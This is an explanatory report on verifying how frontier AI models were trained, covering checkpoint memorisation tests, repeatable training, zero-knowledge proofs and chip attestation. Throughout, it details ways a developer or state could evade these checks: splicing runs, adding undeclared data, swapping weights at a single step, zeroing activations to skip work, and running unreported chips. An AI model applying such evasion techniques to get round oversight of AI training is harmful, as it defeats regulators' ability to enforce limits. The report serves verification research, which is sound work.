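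A single article might show a rise by chance, so the Verifier samples many. It estimates the median rise across the whole dataset and counts how many articles from the declared segment exceed it. If the segment were unrelated to the checkpoint, about half would exceed the median. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much of a segment the Prover could have skipped. Suppose that 10% of the rises on held-out data fall below a certain level, but only 1% of the rises on items the model trained on do. If the Prover skipped half the segment, the skipped items would behave like held-out data, and about 5.5% of the segment's items would fall below that level. Dividing this by 10% gives 0.55, so the Verifier would estimate that the Prover skipped at most 55% of the segment. Because this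 is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to re-run the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined checkpoints of the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, which developed these models, had published the exact order of their training data. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. It faded towards the end of training in the smallest model but was still clear in the last few checkpoints of the largest. This is encouraging for using the test on frontier models, although they have far more than 1 billion weights.

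They then simulated four kinds of cheating on GPT-2:

| Cheat | Simulation | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs into one record, to hide the data behind the second | The record switches to another run after the ninth checkpoint | A sudden jump in the weights, and no lasting memory of the data from before the switch |
| Inventing checkpoints to disguise such a jump | Invented checkpoints lead from the fifth to the last real one | The memorisation test, using 1% of the data |
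| Training on undeclared data | One segment contains 50% extra web text or 5% extra computer code | An unusually large movement of the weights, which re-running confirmed as suspicious |
| Claiming data that the model never trained on | The Prover skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The limit on skipped data, using 1% of the data and 20 random seeds |

The memorisation tests take little computation because they only measure the loss on sampled items. Measuring the loss on an item takes about a third of the computation of training on it, and testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computation of the original run. Re-running one of GPT-2's 18 segments adds another 5.6%, so the Verifier re-runs only the suspicious segments and a few that it picks at random.

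Adding undeclared data is the hardest form of cheating to detect, because the Verifier can't measure the loss on texts it doesn't know about. If the Prover added data to half of the 18 segments, re-running two random segments would include at least one altered segment 76% of the time. If it added data to only one segment, the chance would be 11%, and the Verifier would have to rely on unusual movement of the weights to detect it. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape their tests.

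This gap matters little for a limit on computation, because a small addition barely changes a run's total FLOP, but it undermines a ban on a particular dataset if that dataset is small. The protocol can't yet detect a few copyrighted works in the training data, or the small changes that might give a model a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). Choi and colleagues also leave open whether a Prover could get past the tests by combining several cheats or misreporting its settings.

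The evidence is also uneven, because the table covers only cheats that Choi and colleagues simulated. Some of the forgeries that had defeated Proof-of-Learning are missing because Choi and colleagues considered the seed enough to rule them out. The claim that the seed prevents those forgeries rests on the informal argument about initial weights and data order, not on an experiment.

### A newer test on very small models

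Nguyen and colleagues designed their system, SciCheck, to catch fraud and error in scientific work. The scientist who trains a model commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle root at the end of each epoch. Another scientist, the Verifier, trains a separate reference model by the same procedure. The Verifier compares statistics from the two runs, such as the size and spread of the gradients, and re-runs some segments chosen at random. The choice depends on information that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a public blockchain.

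Tests of SciCheck covered 2,700 runs on three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some of the simulated cheats corrupted the gradients or the training labels, and others fabricated records of training that never took place. SciCheck scored between 0.906 and 0.976 on F1, a measure that combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of cheats caught, where 1 is perfect. It wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. A rate near 4.4% could be awkward for a treaty if every rejection leads to an accusation against a rival state.

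Most of the accuracy came from re-running. The statistical methods detected some of the corrupted runs, but none that Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one with copied statistics. Relying on figures that the Prover reports about its own gradients is therefore risky for regulators. Re-running found wholly fabricated segments about as often as the formula for random spot checks predicts. If 5% of the segments are fabricated, checking 45 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. That calculation doesn't apply to a segment that contains real training with a little undeclared data, because the result might still fall within the tolerance.

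The whole system costs the Verifier 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model once, mostly because of the reference run. No regulator could afford that for a frontier model. Re-running parts of the training took less than 1.5 seconds per submission on these tiny networks, so it is the step worth trying to scale up.

### Making re-runs match exactly

If honest runs matched to the last digit, the Verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes instead of full weights. One way to make them match is to fix the order of additions in every sum. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports how much this slows training of Llama 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each step took 1.6% longer with training texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 tokens and 8.2% longer with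 8,192 tokens. Most of the extra time went on attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text, so the slowdown would probably be greater still with longer texts.

These results are much better than those of Jia and colleagues in 2021. In their experiments, software settings meant to make training repeatable only reduced the error over a full run of ResNet-20 from 0.955 to 0.569, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On ResNet-50, the settings didn't reduce the error at all.

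But the Llama test used only a simple way of sharing the work among chips. Developers of very large models also use "tensor parallelism", which splits the calculations within each layer across several chips, so the chips have to add up their partial results at every layer. For exchanges above 128 megabytes, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found only two settings that kept the order of addition fixed, and these cut the speed of the exchange by 64% and 89%. They estimate that the faster setting could make each training step 6% to 10% longer, though chips may be able to avoid some of the delay by computing while they wait. They propose a purpose-built program that would fix the order without losing speed.

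Fixing the order of additions also works only if the Verifier has the same kind of chips as the developer. Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 add numbers in different patterns and round differently. A Verifier might not be able to buy a rival state's chips, and a developer may use a proprietary chip that nobody else has.

Srivastava and colleagues handle differences between chips by recording how the Prover rounded its results. Both parties calculate in a more precise format than the finished model needs and regularly round to the less precise one. Rounding usually removes the small differences between chips, but it can also enlarge them. In the earlier example, the two totals were 23.3828144 and 23.3828125. The nearest numbers available in 16-bit format are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the smaller total is exactly halfway between them. It rounds down to 23.375, while the larger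 total rounds up to 23.390625. Rounding therefore increases the difference from about 0.000002 to nearly 0.016.

The Prover therefore records "up", and the Verifier's chip rounds up too. But copying every decision would cause errors. If the Prover's total is 23.3750001 and the Verifier's is 23.3749999, the Prover rounds down to 23.375, but rounding down would give the Verifier 23.359375. The Prover therefore records its decision only when the total isn't too close to an available number. Otherwise both chips round to the nearest one.

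Srivastava and colleagues used this method to get identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip when training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 (117 million). They estimate that Proof-of-Learning would need more than 140 times as much storage to bring the error close to zero. But the more precise format takes more time and memory, and laboratories have been moving towards less precise formats to save both.

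### Narrowing down a disagreement

Exact matches also let a judge settle a dispute without repeating the whole run. In the scheme that Srivastava and colleagues tested, a customer who distrusts a training company asks an auditor to repeat the training. The company and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from their checkpoints. If the two roots match, the company trained the model as agreed. If they differ, the parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on only the earlier one. The judge then re-runs only the training between those two checkpoints. With about a million checkpoints, 20 rounds of comparison are enough to find the disputed segment, and a similar search within it could in principle narrow the dispute to a single operation. A company that refuses to show a hash fails the audit.

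The judge has little to do, but the auditor still has to train the whole model again. That might be affordable when a small business pays for fine-tuning, but it would double the cost of a frontier run. Choi and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant for regulators, which they haven't tested. The Verifier picks a segment, and the Prover repeats it on its own chips, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The Verifier then picks a smaller segment between these checkpoints, and the process repeats until the segment is small enough for the Verifier to re-run itself.

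Even with perfect software, some honest segments wouldn't match when re-run, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million chip-hours, roughly what a model with 405 billion weights needs, would have between 100 and 1,000 errors. Suppose a run has 500, each in a different one of its 10,000 segments. A Verifier who re-ran 100 random segments would find about five mismatches even if the record were honest. The Verifier would therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and a cheater could try to pass off deliberate changes as chip errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ask whether statistical tests could tell the two apart, since real errors should be random or follow known patterns of hardware failure. They add that designing such tests would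 first require measuring how often and in what ways current chips fail.

### When the data does not exist yet

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become training data, because the protocol's seed depends on a hash of the whole dataset.

The method can handle data that arrives in instalments if the Prover computes a new seed for each instalment before training on it, and if the instalments are too large for the Prover to try every possible order. A Prover could treat each round of the model's attempts as an instalment and hash them before the next update. This would prevent the Prover from changing the attempts later without detection, but it wouldn't show that the model made them. The Prover could have written some of them itself, passing off forbidden training material as the model's work.

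Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to the process that generates the data. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. If the Prover fixes the random seed and settings in advance, a given checkpoint should always produce the same attempt, so the Verifier can load the checkpoint, regenerate the attempt and compare it with the record. The Verifier also has to check the attempt's reward. In mathematics or programming, the reward may come from a fixed rule, such as whether the program passes its tests, and the Prover can commit to that rule. If a second model assigns the rewards, that model needs its own verified training record, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with fixed rules. They haven't run the extension on a model.

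Checking a model's generated attempts by re-running them would depend heavily on exact numerical matches. A rounding difference changes the weights slightly in ordinary training, but in a generated attempt it may change one token, and every later token depends on the ones before it. The Verifier may then get an entirely different attempt even if the record is honest. Attempts that use outside tools are harder still to check. A website the model searched may have changed by the time of the audit, so the record would have to include what the site returned, and the Verifier would need another way to confirm it.

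This gap affects a growing part of frontier training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still regard pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of data, as the largest block of computation, but they describe reinforcement learning as increasingly important to what frontier models can do. A Verifier who can check only pre-training might miss the stage in which a model acquired a dangerous skill.

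### Known cheats and small models

Choi and colleagues simulated their cheats in a GPT-2 run that used about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the common estimate of six operations per weight per token. Grok 4's training used about 76 million times as much. Liu and Sharma's signed training records have been tested on models of up to 2 billion weights, but that test doesn't show whether a tolerance or a memorisation test would work in a frontier run. The Llama 7B test measured the overhead of making training repeatable and did not measure the chance of catching a cheat.

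Larger experiments could settle whether the known cheats remain detectable at that scale, but they couldn't show that a Prover has no other way to cheat. Jia and colleagues supported their scheme with working code, experiments and a theoretical argument that forgery would take a lot of computation, yet other researchers had exposed weaknesses in it by the following year. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their own tests are provably secure, and present them as an opening proposal for others to attack.

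## Cryptographic proofs that a training run was carried out as declared

A Verifier who re-runs part of a training record has to see checkpoints, data and code. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover would keep these secret and send only evidence that it followed the declared procedure. Researchers can now produce such proofs for the replies of a model with 400 billion weights. For training, they have proved single steps on smaller models, and a plan for covering a frontier run has not been implemented.

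### What a proof guarantees

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the standard requirements for a zero-knowledge proof to language models:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the Prover follows the procedure, the Verifier accepts the proof.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a Prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
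- **Zero knowledge:** the Verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Without completeness, a regulator would accuse honest companies. Soundness protects the regulator from accepting a proof of a false statement, but it doesn't cover anything the statement leaves out.

### Turning a training step into equations

Suppose that a model has a single weight, *w* = 3, and makes a prediction by multiplying its input by *w*. The training example has the input *x* = 2 and the correct answer *y* = 10. With a step size of 1/8, one training step satisfies four equations:

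- *p* = *w* × *x*, so the prediction *p* is 6
- *e* = *p* − *y*, so the error *e* is −4
- *g* = *e* × *x*, so the gradient *g* is −8
- 8*w*′ = 8*w* − *g*, so the new weight *w*′ is 4

The Prover has already handed over hashes of the old weight, the example and the new weight. It then proves that it knows numbers that match these hashes and satisfy all four equations. The Verifier sees the hashes and the equations but not the numbers. Cryptographers call each equation a constraint, and a proof with more constraints takes longer to produce. For functions that simple equations can't express, such as exponentials, the Prover shows that each input appears with its output in a public table.

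Proof systems calculate with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which can let a Prover cheat. If the prime were 97, 10 × 10 would leave a remainder of 3, and a Prover could claim that the product is 3. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime close to 2³¹, and the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹. The designer therefore has to add limits that keep every true value below the prime.

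### Spot-checking a matrix product

Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, which combines each row of one table of numbers with each column of another. In a small example, *A* holds the inputs to a layer and *B* holds the layer's weights:

- *A* has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4).
- *B* has the rows (5, 2) and (1, 6).
- Their product *C* has the rows (11, 10) and (19, 30).

The Prover commits to all three matrices with Merkle roots. The Verifier picks an entry of *C* at random, say the last one, which is 30. It should equal the dot product of the second row of *A* and the second column of *B*, and it does, since 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30. Instead of showing these numbers, as it would in an ordinary spot check, the Prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a row, a column and an entry that match the three roots and satisfy the equation.

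If the Prover had committed to 31 instead of 30, this check would fail, but a check of any other entry would pass. One random check therefore catches the error a quarter of the time.

A shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm catches it almost every time. The Verifier picks random numbers *r*, say (1, 2), and compares *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. *B* × *r* is (9, 13), and multiplying that by *A* gives (31, 79). The correct *C* also gives (31, 79), while the false one gives (31, 81). The check would miss the error only if the second random number were 0. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the shortcut takes about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion.

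But the shortcut needs exact arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and let *A* be the single row (1, 1) and *B* have the rows (100, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). The first entry of *A* × *B* is 100.4, which the computer rounds to 100, so its *C* is (100, 0.4). With *r* = (1, 1), *C* × *r* also rounds to 100. But *B* × *r* is (100, 0.8), so *A* × (*B* × *r*) rounds to 101, and the Verifier rejects an honestly computed result. AI chips also round, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check single entries instead.

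### What the prototypes have proved

The forward pass, in which the model turns an input into a prediction, is the easiest part of training to prove. Training also includes a backward pass, which calculates the gradient, and an update of the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe three proof systems. zkLLM proves a forward pass, zkDL proves training steps for image networks with tens of millions of weights, and VeriLoRA proves training steps for a light form of fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues describe another system for proving training, Kaizen, and present their own, zkLLMPoT.

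| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | One full training step | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion weights | One light fine-tuning step on one small batch | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLM | Language model, 13 billion weights | One forward pass | Under 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion weights | The main operations needed to score a finished model on a test | 131 seconds |

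zkLLMPoT, whose name stands for "proof of training", proves a finished model's test score rather than the training itself. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't tune the model to the test. A regulator could use this to enforce a rule about what a model can do, but not one about how the developer made it. Liang and colleagues chose this approach because they consider proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

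All these systems prove computations on a whole-number version of the model, but chips train in floating point, whose rounding breaks Freivalds' algorithm. A company that serves a model can avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version, at some loss of quality. Solberg found that a whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model picked the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. To avoid the mismatch in training, a developer would have to do the whole run in whole numbers, and according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier developer does all its pre-training in 8-bit whole numbers. If the run used floating point, the proof would cover a different computation from the one that produced the model, and the two could end with very different weights.

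The other limit they share is the amount of computation needed to prove each step. At 250 seconds per step, proving 100,000 steps would take about 290 days, even for light fine-tuning on small batches. Using more chips would shorten that time but would not lower the total cost.

The most pessimistic estimate, by Baker and colleagues in 2025, is that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote the estimate without a derivation. It fits a rule of thumb from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that proving any program takes 100,000 to a million times as long as running it. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the estimate is for general-purpose proofs rather than ones designed for AI. Specialised systems have lower overheads. Xia and colleagues report an overhead of about a thousand times for light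 fine-tuning. If that carried over to full training, proving a $100 million run would cost $100 billion instead of $50 trillion.

### FlashProve and proofs of a model's replies

Proofs of inference, the use of a finished model to produce replies, have improved fastest. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion of about 400 billion.

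The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then attach a proof of about 19 MB to each request. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing it takes, on average, about 72 times the GPU time that a standard program needs to process the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100.

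The proof covers less than a normal conversation. According to Infobae, it is limited to 1,024 tokens, whole-number arithmetic and no random choice of words. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, Infobae adds. The time a proof takes might also leak information about the weights. Solberg notes that, by default, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

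The researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every token, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest provider that kept its usual software would therefore fail the strict check. The researchers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The Lean results don't cover the fast C++ software, although it agreed with a slower, formally checked version on every test proof.

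Solberg's Sable system proves whole replies, including random word choices, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a method that proves the computation in pieces and merges the proofs, and claims the method can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

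A regulator could use proofs of inference to confirm that a company serves the model it submitted for testing. Developers also have reasons to want these proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the proofs protect a model against tampering by insiders.

Proofs of inference don't verify training. Suppose Norland trains a model on forbidden code for cyberattacks, commits to the finished weights and attaches a valid proof to every reply. Each proof shows that those weights produced the reply, but not how the weights were trained.

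FlashProve also cannot simply prove training one step at a time. A finished model needs only one commitment to its weights, but training changes the weights at every step, so each step would need a new one. At 39 minutes each, 100,000 commitments would take more than seven years. A system for training would need a faster way to commit and would also have to prove the backward pass and the weight update. If it did all this with the same overhead as FlashProve, proving a $100 million run would still cost $7 billion to $9 billion.

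### A plan for a whole training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around both limits. Their system would prove the floating-point operations that the chips actually performed, and only a small random sample of them. They believe that a working proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, at a single-digit-percent cost to the training run. Their plan works as follows:

1. The Prover writes a private training specification, which describes one complete training step: the model's architecture, the size and precision of every operation, how the chips exchange results, and how the software loads the data. It publishes a hash of the specification along with Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights.
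2. The Verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The Prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the specification to a real computation.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. Devices on the network separately hash the traffic between servers, so that the Prover isn't the only source of evidence.
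4. The Verifier signs a stretch of the chain, which fixes it, and only then reveals which steps and entries it wants to check.
5. The Prover reloads its stored weights, repeats the chosen step and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove that it ran correctly. The machine doesn't repeat the training. It checks that the results match the committed hashes and that the sampled operations are correct.

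The virtual machine splits each floating-point number into three whole numbers (its sign, exponent and digits) and uses constraints to enforce the chip's rounding rules. One multiplication and one addition together take about 90 constraints. The checking program is public and works for any model, so the Verifier can inspect it without seeing the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the public data to reveal only the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

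A Prover could also commit to a rule before training starts, such as a limit on total FLOP. The proof for each training step would then add that step's computation to a running total and show that the total was still below the limit.

For a model with 405 billion weights, checking a single matrix product in full would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. The plan instead checks 4,605 random entries of each product, and fewer entries of the attention outputs, where each one takes more work to check. This reduces a whole training step to 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, or about seven hours of work for 1,024 chips.

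These are estimates. The main result Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured is the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable. They say that a multiplication and addition might take 50 to 150 constraints, and that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

The seven hours also cover less than a full step of a frontier run, because the calculation assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. The example run uses 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 16 trillion tokens, or 156 million for each of the assumed 100,000 steps. A proof for 2,048 tokens would therefore cover about 1/76,000 of a step. The Verifier would have to pay for many more proofs or sample within the step as well.

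### Does a correct sample show that the whole run was correct?

Like any random spot check, the plan's sampling catches common errors well and rare ones badly. If 1% of the entries in a matrix product are false, the probability that all 4,605 checks miss them is about 10⁻²⁰, but if 0.01% are false, that probability rises to 63%. The Verifier would still catch a Prover that falsified 0.01% of the entries in every product after checking about ten products, but a Prover that cheated in only a few products would be less likely to be caught.

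Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the PCP theorem, under which a very long proof can be checked by reading only a few random positions, provided the Prover first rewrites it in a redundant code. Suppose a record consists of the numbers 3 and 5. The Prover draws a straight line through them and lists its height at many points: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and so on. If the Prover changes the 5 to a 6, the list becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and so on, which differs from the original everywhere except at the first point. When the list is long, reading one random point will almost certainly reveal the change.

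Proof systems such as FlashProve and Sable use codes of this kind, and each proof in the 2026 plan would have similar protection. But the Verifier chooses which steps to prove from the ordinary training record, which is not encoded this way, so the codes don't make a single false step among 100,000 any more likely to be chosen.

Norland could exploit this by copying the weights at step 60,000 to its hidden warehouse, training them there on forbidden data, and loading the result back before step 60,001. Every later operation is correct, and the network devices record the new weights as they travel between servers. Only the update between those two steps is false. If the Verifier checks 1,000 random steps in full, it has a 1% chance of picking the false update. That many checks is at the upper end of what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate costs for in their most demanding case.

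The Verifier could reduce this risk by checking a few entries at every step, since swapping the weights would make most entries of at least one operation wrong. But the Prover would then have to answer before its chips overwrote the intermediate results, or repeat the entire run. The Verifier could also look for a sudden jump in the weights, which exposed joined runs in the tests by Choi and colleagues, though Norland could make the jump smaller by bringing the weights back in stages.

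Undeclared data causes a similar problem. If Norland trains on a forbidden batch, the matrix products are still calculated correctly, so checking them at random finds nothing. The Verifier has to check specifically that batches come from the committed dataset. If Norland uses α times as much data as it declared, *Q* such checks detect this with probability 1 − α^(−*Q*). For 99% confidence, the Verifier needs 7 checks if Norland doubled its data, 49 if it added 10%, and 463 if it added 1%.

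The plan is more convincing for a limit on computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a Prover who wants to exceed such a limit must train a larger model, use more data or take more steps. If the weight matrices are larger than declared, their entries won't be where the specification puts them. Extra layers would make the recorded gradients wrong, and extra steps would show up in the count of messages between servers. These checks need few resources because each looks for a specific lie. But they apply only to the cluster the Verifier is watching, so they wouldn't cover the computation in Norland's warehouse.

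Research on inference has run into the same difficulty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replaced full proofs with random checks of a committed record, cutting proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Song (2026), an independent researcher, calculates in the preprint *FlashProve-Next* how much cheating such checks allow. At the default settings of Song's system, a provider could skip just under half the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315.

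Song also describes a cheat that such sampling would mostly miss. A provider sets the intermediate values for the earlier part of a text to zero at one layer. Later layers then multiply zeros, which takes little work and still counts as correct. Song estimates that the provider could save about 70% of the work of processing the text while only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong. Song leaves this cheat out of the system's guarantee because it is unlikely in commercial use, but a regulator facing a hostile state couldn't assume that.

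### The open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen problems that stand between their plan and a working system:

| Area | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A cheaper check for floating-point matrix products than sampling single entries; fewer constraints per multiplication; a proof of the backward pass |
| Repeatable training | A fast, exactly repeatable backward pass for attention; rules that describe how each maker's chips round |
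| Independent evidence | An open-design device that can hash network traffic at full speed; a way to match that traffic to the training record; a view of the traffic inside a server; a test that tells chip errors from cheating |
| Coverage and tools | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs spread over several data centres; software that turns training code into a specification |

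They regard the backward pass as the greatest risk. Systems such as Kaizen have proved that it was computed correctly for small image networks in whole-number arithmetic, but nobody has done so for a full language model in the floating-point format that chips use. Their first target is a language model with one million weights, whose gradients would have to match the chip's exactly. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

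Even if everything else worked, the plan would cover only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many frontier models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts. In these, a small network decides during training which experts process each token, so the specification can't list the operations in advance. The Prover would also have to commit to those decisions and prove that the network made them.

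The plan also has no independent check on what happens inside a server. With tensor parallelism, the chips that share a layer's calculations are usually in one server and exchange results over internal links that the network devices can't monitor. For this traffic, the Verifier has only the Prover's own hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a protected area on each chip could hash the internal traffic and sign the result. Current Nvidia chips have such an area, but it lacks the interface and speed to do this, and the Verifier would have to trust the chip's report about itself.

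## What security testing shows about chips that report on themselves

A chip that signs reports about its own work can give the Verifier evidence with far less added computing time than a cryptographic proof. Nvidia's B200 chips can already sign such reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that training takes about 10% to 13% longer in the mode that supports this. By comparison, FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of the work it proves. But a proof is sound even if the Prover controls every machine that produced it, while a signed report is only as reliable as the chip that signed it, which is in the Prover's building.

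### How a chip signs a report

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device sends someone elsewhere a signed report about its own software. On an AI chip it works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, where software can't read it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code hashes the firmware before running it. The firmware then hashes the next program, and so on. Engineers call the combined hash the "measurement".
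3. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. This stops the Prover from sending an old report again.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with that of software it has approved.

The toy hash from earlier can show why the key matters. If the firmware is the number 12 and the training program is 25, their hashes are 47 and 43, and 4743 hashes to 03, which is the measurement. To sign it with the secret key 7, the chip raises 3 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 9. The Verifier knows only the public checking rule, which is to cube the signature, divide by 33 and compare the remainder with the measurement. Since 9³ is 729, the remainder is 3, so the signature is valid. If the Prover had replaced program 25 with 26, the measurement would have been 32, which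 the Verifier hasn't approved.

Real keys are long enough that nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. But anyone who gets the secret key, 7, can sign the measurement 03 on a machine running something else.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines attestation with isolation. Asad and Grunseid tested one that joins an Intel processor to eight B200 AI chips. The hardware encrypts the processor's memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have, detects tampering with that memory, and encrypts the links among the AI chips and between them and the processor. Not every generation has the same protection. The older H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory while it works, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

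Companies built trusted execution environments (TEEs) for customers who rent a machine and don't want its operator to read their data. In a verification regime, the operator is often the Prover, so the TEE has to protect the report from the machine's owner.

### What a signed report leaves out

The measurement covers the software loaded at launch. Suppose all 8,000 of Norland's declared chips attest that they started an approved training program. The Verifier then knows which program started on which chips, but not what data it read or how long it ran. Norland could restart the chips with protected mode switched off and use them for something else. The 40,000 chips in its warehouse would send no reports.

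An approved program could close part of this gap by hashing every batch, counting the operations and signing a running log. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) describes several research systems that do some of this. Atlas logs training steps inside an Intel TEE. AICert ties the settings, the hashes of the dataset and the final weights to the measurements taken when the machine starts, but it supports only fine-tuning in a fixed environment. If the Verifier has inspected such a program, a report could cover the data and the amount of training. To show that no other run took place, the Verifier would also need a complete list of chips and a signed account of every hour from each one, including idle hours.

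A valid report can also describe faulty software. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, warns that flaws in the program, the operating system or the firmware inside the protected area remain the user's responsibility. The security company Eclypsium reports a related danger in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). It says that it and Nvidia demonstrated in October that an attack on AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by the usual security controls.

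Asad and Grunseid note that protected mode disables detailed profiling of the chip's work, because the timings could leak secrets. A Verifier therefore couldn't use this data to tell training from other work.

### Working systems and their cost

Nvidia's protected mode is the most mature of these systems. In the B200 tests, it increased the time for a 16-bit training step on a model with 41 billion weights from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. A mixture-of-experts model of about the same size took 11% longer. All the delay came from encrypting traffic between chips. Training with one 8-bit setting took 24% longer, which is a drawback because 8-bit training is now common. Protected mode slowed the running of a finished model by only 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with standard software.

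These figures come from one server, and a frontier run uses thousands of chips across many servers. Protected mode blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different servers, so the data travels encrypted through the main processor at about 10 GB a second per chip. In the 41-billion-weight example, each chip's share of the gradients is about 10 GB, so exchanging them between servers would add at least a second in each direction to every step, unless the chips could compute during the transfer. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, didn't measure this delay. They expect a newer standard to allow direct transfers again, but their test machine didn't support it.

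AIBoMGen, a system built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, needs no special hardware. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings to a platform, which runs the training. The platform also hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record of them, so anyone can later detect changes to the files. On a single consumer graphics chip, producing the record added about 0.4 seconds to jobs that took between 13 and 231 seconds, or 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest.

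The low cost depends on trusting the platform, which keeps the signing key and doesn't let developers run their own code. It accepts only a few standard kinds of job, such as classifying images. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. That might suit small developers, but a frontier company trains in its own or rented data centres with its own code. If the company also ran the platform, the Prover would be signing its own record. The record would also show only which files were used in training, so someone would still have to check whether the rules allowed them.

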